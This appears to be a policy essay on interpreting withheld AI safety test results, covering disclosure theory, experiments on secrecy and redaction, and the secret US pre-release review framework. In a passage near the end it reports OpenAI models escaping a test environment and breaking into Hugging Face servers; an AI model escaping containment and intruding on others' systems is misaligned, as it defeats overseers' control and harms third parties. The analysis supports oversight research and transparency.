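Some results have to stay secret for good reasons, and this changes what a careful reader should infer from a missing result. Suppose 20% of developers have a bad result. A share *q* of all developers must keep their results secret whether they are good or bad, for example because the whole subject is classified. The others can publish, and do so only if the result is good.

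All the developers with bad results stay silent, which is 20% of the total. The silent group also includes those with good results they can't publish. Altogether, a share *q* stays silent because it must, and 20% of the rest stay silent because they have something to hide. The chance that a silent developer has a bad result is therefore:

P(bad, given silence) = 0.2 / (*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*))

For 1,000 developers, this gives:

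| Share that must stay secret (*q*) | Silent developers | Silent developers with a bad result | Chance that a silent developer has a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 | 200 | 83% |
| 50% | 600 | 200 | 33% |
| 90% | 920 | 200 | 22% |

Silence is strong evidence of a bad result only when good reasons for secrecy are rare. When they are common, the reader's estimate of the chance of a bad result stays near the 20% it was before the silence. A developer's statement that it has a good reason doesn't change this, since a developer with a bad result could say the same.

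If an independent reviewer who has seen the evidence confirms that the result had to stay secret whether it was good or bad, the reader can learn nothing about the result from the silence. The chance that it is bad then returns to 20%. That is a drop from 83% when *q* is 5%, but a drop of only two points when *q* is 90%, so confirmation is most useful in fields where few developers have a real reason to keep quiet. If the reviewer instead finds that the developer was free to publish, the reader can conclude that the result was bad.

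Even a few mistakes by the reviewer make confirmation less reassuring. If the reviewer accepts every good reason but also one false reason in ten, then at *q* = 5% the reviewer approves 69 of the 1,000 developers, 29 of whom have bad results. The chance that an approved developer has bad results is then 42%, about twice what it would be with a perfect reviewer.

The calculation also assumes that good and bad results are equally likely to need secrecy. In safety testing that is often untrue, because a detailed account of a model helping with an attack is more dangerous to publish than an account of a model failing to help. Suppose bad results are four times as likely as good ones to need secrecy. Then even if a reviewer correctly confirms that a result needed secrecy, there is a 50% chance that the result is bad.

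A developer can avoid this problem by deciding before the test what to keep secret, based on the subject and not the result. It could announce that it will never publish answers to individual questions about nerve agents but will always publish the overall score. A reviewer then only has to confirm that the developer followed the rule. The reviewer can also say whether the hidden evidence strengthens or weakens the developer's claims, as METR did in October 2026 when it reported that missing examples made Anthropic's monitoring look stronger than it was.

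Some developers will also have reasons to keep quiet that depend on what they may want to withhold later. Jin and colleagues cite Grubb (2011), who argued that a company may withhold even good news because publishing it now would make a later silence harder to explain. A developer that has published its refusal rate for three models in a row will face questions if it leaves out the fourth. This is a drawback for the developer, but it helps readers, who can notice a missing number much more easily if they are used to seeing it.

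### When nobody knows how many tests there were

A published result can also be incomplete if the developer ran more tests than it reported. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, can then run others in private, and chooses which outcomes to reveal. The audience doesn't know how many extra experiments the sender can run.

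They find that if the audience is uncertain enough about this, and the sender could gain by picking results after its ideal experiment, the sender always does worse than if it could rule out the extra experiments. The ability to run secret tests can therefore hurt the party that has it, which gives developers a selfish reason to keep a public record of every test run. The record would show that the developer had no other results to hide, which publishing one good score can't do.

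### Silence that keeps a warning from rivals

Developers sometimes withhold results for reasons that have little to do with their reputation. Ding models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability in its model. A warning helps defenders patch software or tighten filters, which lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. But because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, a rival may also infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead, and speed up its own research. Laboratories with a lead lose most from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

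As a numerical example, suppose that 60% of laboratories with such a finding are ahead, and that speeding up is worthwhile for the rival only if the laboratory giving the warning has at least a 50% chance of being ahead. A warning is worth 2 units to the laboratory. If the rival speeds up, a laboratory that is ahead loses 2 units and one that is not ahead loses 1. The laboratory also loses a random amount between 0 and 10 units by preparing the warning.

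With these numbers, under Ding's formulas, 10% of the leading laboratories and 15% of the others give a warning, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. It doesn't always speed up because the leaders would then stop giving warnings, and no laboratory that gave one would be worth chasing. If a government reward raises the value of a warning to 3 units, 15% of the leaders and 22.5% of the others give one, but the rival speeds up after 75% of warnings. In both cases, exactly half of the warnings come from laboratories that are ahead. Someone who looked only at the published warnings would see more of the same kind, but would miss that the rival was speeding up more often.

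In this example, at least 77% of laboratories with a dangerous finding stay silent, so an outsider can't infer from silence that a laboratory found nothing dangerous. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel for warnings alongside public ones can sharply reduce how often each public warning prompts a rival to race. If a laboratory's only gain from warning is a lower risk of the shared accident, voluntary warnings reduce the total risk even though they also encourage racing. Large outside rewards for warning can reverse that result. These results are all theoretical, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's April warning changed OpenAI's plans.

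### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Jin and colleagues tested unravelling in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, with rules that satisfied nearly all of the theory's assumptions. In each round, a computer paired the participants at random and gave one member of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing. The other participant, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Everyone knew that each number was equally likely and that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen not to report.

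The 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds. Some always played the same role, while others could change roles from round to round. Only one group learned the true number after each round.

Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time, but they reported a 2 only 44.5% of the time. According to the theory, they should always have reported it. Receivers consistently thought the hidden numbers were higher than they were:

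| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average hidden number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Receivers treated silence as bad news, but their guesses were still too high on average. Someone who drew no conclusion from silence would have guessed 3. The average guess without feedback was well below that, but it should have been about 1.7 or 1.8, so receivers made only about 60% of the adjustment needed.

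The likely reason is that receivers misjudged which numbers senders were hiding. When Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards, receivers without feedback thought senders had reported about 27% of the 2s, but the true figure was about 42%. They made a similar mistake about the 3s, so they believed the hidden numbers included more 2s and 3s than they did. Senders predicted receivers' behavior much better. Those in fixed roles expected receivers to guess 2.27 on average for a hidden number, and the actual average was 2.24. Because that average was above 2, hiding a 2 was a good decision.

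Jin and colleagues had some participants make one more decision for ten times the usual payment, and receivers did not do significantly better. In a version with ten numbers instead of five, 84 further participants still overestimated the hidden numbers, by an average of 0.8.

By the last 15 rounds, receivers who got feedback after each round were overestimating hidden numbers by only 0.03, and senders were hiding fewer 2s. After the main experiment, Jin and colleagues showed participants in the changing-role groups how often senders had reported and hidden each number. This was enough to work out the average hidden number, but over the next five rounds guesses did not significantly improve and if anything rose.

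This is discouraging for AI safety, because readers seldom find out what a withheld result was. Jin and colleagues compare the crunchiness of cereal, which buyers can judge at the first bite, with the fat content of salad dressing, which they can't. An unpublished test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is an extreme case of the second kind, because the developer may never publish the result and the harm is very rare. Publishing old results when the need for secrecy ends would give readers some feedback. The experiment suggests that revealing particular results that readers had already formed a view about would help more than publishing yearly totals.

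Silence was also very easy to notice in the laboratory. A receiver saw a blank space and knew exactly what it meant, while a reader of a 200-page system card may not realise that a test is missing. Readers of safety reports could therefore be less sceptical than the participants were. But some are specialists who have read many such reports, and they may be more sceptical.

How people read missing results also depends on what they want to believe. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet ran similar games in which the hidden information was sometimes about the receivers themselves. Compared with a neutral game, receivers were less sceptical of silence when the sceptical conclusion would have hurt their self-image, but no more sceptical when it would have flattered them. Employees, investors and enthusiastic users of an AI company might make a similar mistake about its missing results,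 although their interest is mostly in the company's success rather than their own ability.

Too little scepticism would do the most harm where few developers have a legitimate reason to withhold results. Suppose readers of safety reports also made only 60% of the right adjustment. If 5% of developers had to keep their results secret, readers would put the chance that a withheld result was bad at 58%, when it was really 83%. If 90% had to, readers would put it at 21%, when it was really 22%.

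### Redactions in a reassuring report

A developer that publishes a report with parts blacked out, unlike one that stays silent, shows readers some evidence along with a visible gap. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues tested how people react to such redactions, using the case of TWA Flight 800, which exploded near New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in a tank, but a well-known conspiracy theory blames a US Navy missile.

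In 2014, 2,524 people recruited online read a short article that described both explanations. One group then read three government documents supporting the official account. Another group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so they looked redacted but contained every word the first group saw. A control group read old recipes. All three groups then rated five statements about the crash, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 6, where higher numbers meant more belief in a conspiracy.

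The second study, in 2015, had 2,515 new participants. This time, everyone who saw the black boxes also read a note saying that the government had made the redactions to protect aviation safety and national security.

| Average belief in a conspiracy | First study, no reason given | Second study, reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Documents without redactions | 2.32 | 2.35 |
| Documents with apparent redactions | 2.52 | 2.50 |
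| No documents (controls) | 2.60 | 2.64 |

In both studies, people who saw text with blacked-out redactions believed in a conspiracy more than people who saw the same text without them. The redactions cancelled about 70% of the documents' reassuring effect in the first study and about half of it in the second. In the first study, the redacted documents did not reassure people significantly more than the recipes did. The share of people who on average leaned towards the conspiracy was 24% with redactions and 18% without in the first study, and 24% and 20% in the second.

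The studies can't show whether giving a reason for the redactions reduced the damage. The gap between the two sets of documents fell from 0.20 in the first study to 0.15 in the second, but a difference of 0.05 between separate studies could easily be chance. All the readers of redacted documents in the second study got the reason, so there was no group without it to compare them with. The studies do show that a plausible reason from the party that made the redactions did not remove their effect. Nobody tested a reason that an independent reviewer had confirmed, which is the case that matters most for AI evaluations.

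Nyhan and colleagues expected people inclined towards conspiracy theories to react most strongly to redactions, but found no consistent difference. A developer therefore can't assume that only those people will mind its redactions.

The effects were small, but Nyhan and colleagues think they would be larger for real redactions, because the ones in the studies hid no information. Control participants had read that official documents existed, but nobody had refused to show them any. A developer therefore can't learn from these studies whether people would react better to a redacted report than to an open refusal to publish one.

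The official account of the crash was well supported, so when the redactions lowered people's confidence in it, their beliefs became less accurate. But a developer's claim that its model is safe may be wrong, and then the same loss of confidence would make readers' beliefs more accurate.

### Which reasons people accept

Other experiments suggest that people care about who chose the secrecy and why. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, by John, Barasz and Norton, reports seven experiments on people who decline to share facts about themselves. Others judged these people badly when they had chosen to hide the information, mainly because they seemed less trustworthy. The people hiding information did not foresee this. A developer may similarly underestimate how bad a refusal looks to people who think it could have answered.

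In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick (2023) randomly varied the reason a government gave for negotiating in secret. American adults generally disliked secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. If the same is true of AI, readers will more readily accept a redaction that keeps instructions for making a weapon from attackers than one that protects a company from embarrassment. Companies would then also have an incentive to describe embarrassing results as dangerous.

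Secrecy can lower support even when the outcome is the same. In *Estimating the causal effect of transparency on policy evaluations*, a German survey experiment, people were almost 16% less likely to approve of an agreement negotiated in secret than of an identical one negotiated openly.

### When secrecy makes evidence look better

Secrecy can also have the opposite effect. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on US foreign policy. People gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign candidates. They judged a government document to be of higher quality when it seemed secret, and they thought better of other people's decisions when those were based on secret information.

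This last finding is the closest to an AI safety claim. When a company or government announces that a model passed a classified test, it asks the public to approve a decision based on evidence the public can't see. The experiment suggests that some people will take the secrecy as a sign that the evidence is good. Selective leaks may have a similar effect. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to study what happens when unnamed officials reveal part of a secret about military action. It argues that these leaks can raise public support because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

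These results don't necessarily contradict the redaction studies. Nyhan and colleagues' readers could see that someone had apparently removed part of an account that was supposed to settle a dispute. In the secrecy experiments, people learned that someone competent had used privileged information, and nothing pointed to a cover-up. A safety report that says "experts with security clearance reviewed the full results" is more like the secrecy experiments, while a page of black boxes is more like the redaction studies, even if both reports withhold the same material.

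When people learn about doubts also affects how they react. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults an announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Half saw a version that sounded certain, and half saw one that admitted uncertainty. After everyone read conflicting information, those who had seen the certain version lost more trust in the government and more of their intention to get vaccinated. A developer that leaves the doubts out of a safety report might keep people's confidence for a while and then lose more of it when the doubts come out, as happened to Epoch AI when readers learned who owned the FrontierMath problems.

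### What surveys on publishing safety results measure

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 US adults, found that 89% supported requiring companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful AI systems, including 55% who supported it strongly. It also found that 89% wanted independent review before release and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

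Such broad support is good evidence that a disclosure law would be popular, but it doesn't show that publishing results would raise trust. Verasight asked people about a policy and didn't show them any test results. If companies published, people would react to the results, and a report that a model had exceeded a danger threshold might reasonably make them trust the company less. People can also want disclosure because they distrust companies and expect it to expose them. In the same poll, 43% thought the industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public.

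The wording may also have raised the figure. The published answers to the disclosure question are all for or against and add up to 100%, so it apparently had no "don't know" option. Many people chose such an option on questions that offered one. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, while 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic. Many supporters of publication have probably never thought about what a company would publish or how they would read it.

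In a Pew Research Center survey, 57% of US adults said they trusted scientific findings more when the researchers made their data public, and 52% said the same of findings reviewed by an independent committee. 58% said they trusted findings less if industry groups had funded the research. These answers are people's predictions about themselves. The people who hid personal information in John and colleagues' experiments failed to predict how others would react, and people may be no better at predicting their own reactions. To measure an effect on trust, researchers have to randomly assign people to see otherwise identical information with or without the data, then compare their answers.

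### The closest experiment on AI companies

No published experiment seems to have tested how people read missing AI safety results, so the evidence comes mostly from number games, a plane crash, diplomacy and vaccines.

The closest experiment on AI is about AI companies in general. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, had 600 people in Singapore grade short descriptions of imaginary AI companies. The descriptions varied in five ways, including how much the company explained about its technology, whose standards it followed and how well its technology handled complex situations. Each person graded 40 descriptions, and the researchers discarded each person's first 13 grades as practice.

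Companies that fully explained how their technology worked got grades 1.82 points higher than companies that gave no explanation. "Selective" explanations raised grades by 0.87 points, nearly half as much. Following international standards instead of internal ones added 0.62 points. Having technology that could handle many complex environments, instead of only standard ones, added just 0.14 points.

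Participants in the experiment read only that the company gave an explanation, not the explanation itself, and Prissé and colleagues note that nothing suggested ordinary people could understand it. Trust rose because the company appeared open, whatever the explanations contained. A real company could exploit this by publishing a long safety report that leaves out its most important results. It would look open to most readers and, if the Singapore figures are any guide, get much of the credit for full disclosure.

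Openness doesn't always increase trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews research on people and organisations that admit to using AI in their work, including 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which the admission consistently reduced trust. Admitting to AI use is very different from publishing a safety test, but these experiments suggest that an honest developer may not get credit for its honesty, at least at first.

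A direct experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could take real safety reports, some of which later proved right and some wrong, and randomly assign readers to see the full results, a summary, a redacted version with the company's reason for the redactions, or a redacted version with a reviewer's confirmation of that reason. They would then ask readers how likely each model is to be dangerous and compare the answers with what happened. Measuring only trust would be a mistake, because a report that made everyone trust an unsafe model would get the best score.

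### When withholding lowers confidence, leaves it unchanged or leaves it too high

Withholding results is most likely to lower readers' confidence when they notice that results are missing, believe the developer could have provided them, and suspect it is avoiding criticism. Confidence can also fall later, if the developer first sounds certain or independent and the missing facts then come out. Whether this loss of confidence is justified depends on how often developers have a real need for secrecy. If almost all of them do, readers who assume the worst are unfair to developers with good results.

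Readers' confidence should stay the same only if the decision to withhold a result reveals nothing about that result. They can reasonably conclude this if the developer set the secrecy rule before the test, applied it to good and bad results alike, and had someone independent confirm both. They should then keep their earlier opinion, because a good reason for secrecy is still not evidence that a model is safe. It is an open question whether ordinary readers would reason this way. Their confidence may also stay the same because they didn't notice the omission, which is much less reassuring.

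Readers are likely to be too confident when they don't know that a test took place, when they know but never learn what earlier withheld results showed, or when they take secrecy or an outsider's presence as a sign of quality. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a developer lets evaluators work inside the company and the public learns only that the assessment happened. People might take the developer's participation as evidence that its practices were adequate, even if the evaluators had found serious problems. Publishing the evaluators' overall judgement, even when it is unfavourable, would prevent this without revealing the confidential details.

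## Judging government tests whose results or rules are secret

In 2026 the US government began reviewing the most capable AI models before their release, under rules it has shown to some companies but not to the public. Outsiders can't tell what the reviews found or what standard the reviewers applied. The secret standard is the bigger problem, because a published "pass" means little to someone who doesn't know what passing required.

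### The reported halt on test reports

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. When it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's public list includes reports on only a handful of models.

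On June 2, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the reply Gizmodo quotes, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

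Members of both parties in Congress took the report seriously. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Secretary why the government had blocked the reports.

If officials did order a halt, it was not total. CAISI published work on three Chinese models: an assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute on July 23, and later an item on GLM-5.3. An Associated Press story from November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), is too strong in stating that the centre has stopped publishing its research. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards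 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

NIST lists no report devoted to an American model since June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The last one is a joint test with the British institute from before that change. The gap since then is weak evidence of a new policy, because most results on American models were already unavailable to the public.

Khanna also complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration, in its AI Action Plan, had told it to publish them "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on this. The report on DeepSeek V4, which CAISI (2026) released on May 1, before the June instruction, has none either, so that instruction can't be the whole explanation. The fear of cyberattacks can't be the whole explanation either, since evidence that a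 model repeats propaganda would not help a hacker.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned in July. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics worried that officials might alter or tone down its findings. Publishing the results would help settle that disagreement, because it is harder for an agency to soften a result that outsiders can compare with their own tests.

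### A framework shown to selected companies

The June order created a classified benchmarking process, which determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, developers ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access, and allow the selection of "trusted partners" that get the model before everyone else. The *Complaint* (2026) from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued to obtain the rules, points out that the order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. According to Budd's letter, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

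The government began restricting models before it finished the framework. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued a directive to Anthropic under its export-control powers, and within ninety minutes the company had suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 first came back only for trusted partners. The department did not publish their names or explain how it had chosen them. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed to limit its newest models to customers vetted by the government, but it presents this as its belief and does not claim to have documents proving it.

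On August 3, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official declined to describe it and, according to the complaint, said that although some things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor reported that the White House had previewed the framework to selected technology companies, but generally not to smaller or open-source developers (cited in Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*).

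### The lawsuit and the 60 pages

On August 7, Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents, to ask four agencies for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of participants, and how the government decides who gets early access. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It sued on September 1.

The first release came quickly, but its 132 pages were mostly blank apart from the names of officials. Marcus (2026) reproduced some of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce the key documents despite that agreement.

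On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. It did provide an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

| Records | Pages | Description in the index | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and privilege for internal advice |
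| 1 | 7 | Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | Privilege for internal advice |
| 28 | 46 | Emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | National security, the cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

The emails listed in this index date from June 25 to September 17, so the government began clearing trusted partners about five weeks before the date on the framework. It either used earlier criteria, which may differ from the final ones, or made its first decisions without settled criteria.

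### Which reasons cover which secrets

National security is a good reason to withhold some test results, such as the transcript of a successful attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold a score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives cybersecurity scores for several American models, including 57.2% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into attacks. The assessment came out weeks after the reported halt, and Mythos was one of the models officials were reportedly worried about. Evidently the government did not consider every such score too dangerous to publish.

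A government may also have reason to hide an exact threshold. A developer who knew it could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn what the United States fears. But these risks don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long a review takes or whether a company can appeal.

Agencies can withhold information on national security grounds only if it is classified, but in August the White House official described the framework as unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, the seven pages may contain some classified passages, or the government may have classified the document later. The first two explanations would be easier to accept if the government had released part of the document. The law requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and according to the October letter, nothing in any of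 the 60 pages can be separated.

The other grounds fit some records better than others. The privilege for internal advice lets officials discuss drafts candidly, so it is a natural reason to withhold the draft order. It normally protects discussion before a decision, not the rules officials then adopt, although a related privilege for the president's communications can cover final documents. The cybersecurity law protects information about threats that companies share with the government, so it is an odd basis for withholding a framework the government wrote.

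The government says it drew the names of its trusted partners from AI companies' customer lists, so business confidentiality is a reasonable reason to withhold them. But the government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without naming any customer.

The Freedom of Information Act allows a judge to read the seven pages in private, which can settle much of this. The judge would act as the outside reviewer, and the public would learn at least whether the grounds for withholding the pages were sound. The court would not decide whether the framework is any good.

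### What a pass could mean

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. A government review is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claim that its model is safe. If the public doesn't know who the evaluators are, what they assumed or what they tested, it has to take the word of the White House and the company.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the meaning of a pass depends on the hidden standard. Suppose 10% of the models that companies submit are dangerous. A strict review passes 5% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones. A lax review passes 80% of the dangerous models and 99% of the safe ones. A pass from the strict review lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.6%, while a pass from the lax review lowers it only to 8%. Someone who doesn't know which review took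 place can't tell whether the pass is strong evidence of safety or almost none.

The American review may not have a pass mark. According to the complaint, the order provides for a decision on whether a model is covered and for a period of early access, but not for approval. When a model comes out after a review, it may have passed a safety test or fallen below the threshold for coverage, or the 30 days may have run out. The public could easily mistake any of these for an official finding that the model is safe.

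Secrecy also gives large companies an advantage, because a company that has read the framework can prepare for the review and plan its release date around it, while one that hasn't must guess. Small developers can't check whether their models are near the threshold because it is secret, though the government could reply that few of those models are. Guessing is especially risky for open-source developers, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, and Stan reports that they made a similar argument about entrenching the biggest companies.

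Customers face the same problem. If a bank or security firm gets a new model weeks before its competitors do, it can use the model to find its own software flaws first. Protect Democracy argues that the firms left out cannot know why they were excluded or what they are missing.

Favouritism is harder to assess because the usual test is to compare similar cases under a known rule, and here the rule is secret. Earlier in 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The Commerce Department later forced Anthropic to suspend two models, while OpenAI apparently negotiated. This does not prove that politics played a part, and the models may have differed in ways that justified the different treatment. As Cato notes, suspicion of favouritism applies to approvals as well as refusals, so secrecy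 can also harm a company that has honestly passed.

Secrecy also makes it harder for independent safety researchers to decide what to work on. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy points out that researchers studying this kind of failure don't know whether the government's review tests for it. They may be duplicating the government's work, or neither may be testing for a problem because each assumes the other is.

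### What the law makes developers disclose

Legislators have thought much more about secrecy by companies than by agencies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and explain any redactions. It also requires them to report on internal use, but only to state officials.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, including on redactions. When it takes effect in January 2027, developers will have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

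The difference between what officials and the public see is greater under the EU's code of practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a full report on each model that poses systemic risk, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The company can redact that summary to protect its safeguards and commercial secrets. California requires companies to explain each redaction to readers, but the code doesn't.

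California's approach is better at helping readers judge an omission, while the EU's is better at helping officials find a false claim. A good law would do both. But these duties all fall on developers, and none requires a government agency to publish its own test results or criteria. California's rule would work just as well for an agency. If it had applied to the October letter, the government would have had to describe the kind of material in each part of the seven pages and give a reason for withholding that part.

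### What an agency could publish safely

CAISI's reports are the best evidence that an agency can publish useful results without exposing dangerous details. The GLM-5.2 assessment describes each test, gives most scores with a margin of error, and states which safeguards were on. CAISI also repeated two of the developer's tests to check that it had set the model up correctly. It kept several sets of questions private, including the biology questions and PortBench, a set of programming tasks.

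Results from private questions can be informative. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 model was about level with American models that were two months old. In CAISI's tests, some of them private, it was level with one that was eight months old. V4 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified (74% to 79%) and by 16 points on the private PortBench (44% to 60%). CAISI chose its tests in advance, so readers have less reason to suspect that it picked the ones on which V4 did badly.

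Publication also lets outsiders find discrepancies and ask about them. The July 17 assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points, while *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the same model 24%. Different settings could explain the gap, which is too small to change either report's conclusion.

These reports also have gaps. CAISI doesn't give the number of biology questions, although the number alone would hardly help anyone make a weapon. It does disclose that its private set of malicious cyber requests has 30 questions, so a reader can work out that a model that refused all of them could still comply with up to about 10% of such requests. The reports also compare models with each other without stating what level would be too dangerous, so they can't replace published criteria for a review.

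An agency that reviews models before release could divide its information like this:

| Subject | Publish | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Who decides, the subjects tested, time limits, appeals, and the general definition of a covered model | Exact thresholds that would help someone evade the review or plan an attack |
| Tests | Number of tasks, marking method, tools, attempts, and safeguards on or off | Dangerous questions, answers and transcripts |
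| Decisions | Every model reviewed, the dates, and whether it passed, failed or was not covered | Details of unreleased models until release |
| Early access | Criteria for choosing partners, and how many applied and succeeded | Customer names, where there is a real need |

The list of models should include those whose reviews the agency abandoned and those the developer withdrew, or readers will see only the successes. An unreleased model can be listed by number and named later.

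Publishing each decision reveals a little about the threshold. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured scores of 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. If an agency announced that Opus 4.8 had passed a cybersecurity review and Mythos Preview had failed, people might guess that the limit lay between those scores. The guess would be rough if the review combined several tests, some of them private. An agency that considered this too revealing could publish decisions in batches, but it should say so in its rules.

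For results, an agency could also follow the British institute UK AISI, which sorts its narrow cybersecurity tasks into four levels of difficulty. By publishing a success rate for each level, the agency would show the public roughly what a model can do without describing any attacks. It could put more sensitive findings in a classified annex. In August, according to MeriTalk, a group of senators similarly asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on access to AI models, with a classified annex if necessary.

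If the exact criteria have to stay secret, the agency can still show that it applied the same ones to everyone. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the classified criteria before the first review, and a new, dated one whenever it changed them. An inspector with security clearance could later check that the agency used the same file for Anthropic's model as for OpenAI's. This would make it much harder to secretly alter the criteria for a favoured company, though it would not show that the criteria were good.

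The inspector should publish a report on whether the agency followed its rules, how often it made exceptions, whether officials outside the testing team changed any decisions, and whether the secret material supports the published results. The inspector should check every review rather than a random sample, since there are few enough to check them all. If an agency reviewed 20 models in a year and bent its rules for four of them, an inspector who checked five at random would have a 28% chance of missing all four.

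The inspector must also be independent of the people who make the decisions. The Commerce Department has an inspector general, but the Executive Office of the President, which contains the National Cyber Director's office, does not. Congress could give the job to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for it and already has staff with security clearance. Congress would need to guarantee access to the full criteria and results by law, because the White House could otherwise withhold them from the inspector.
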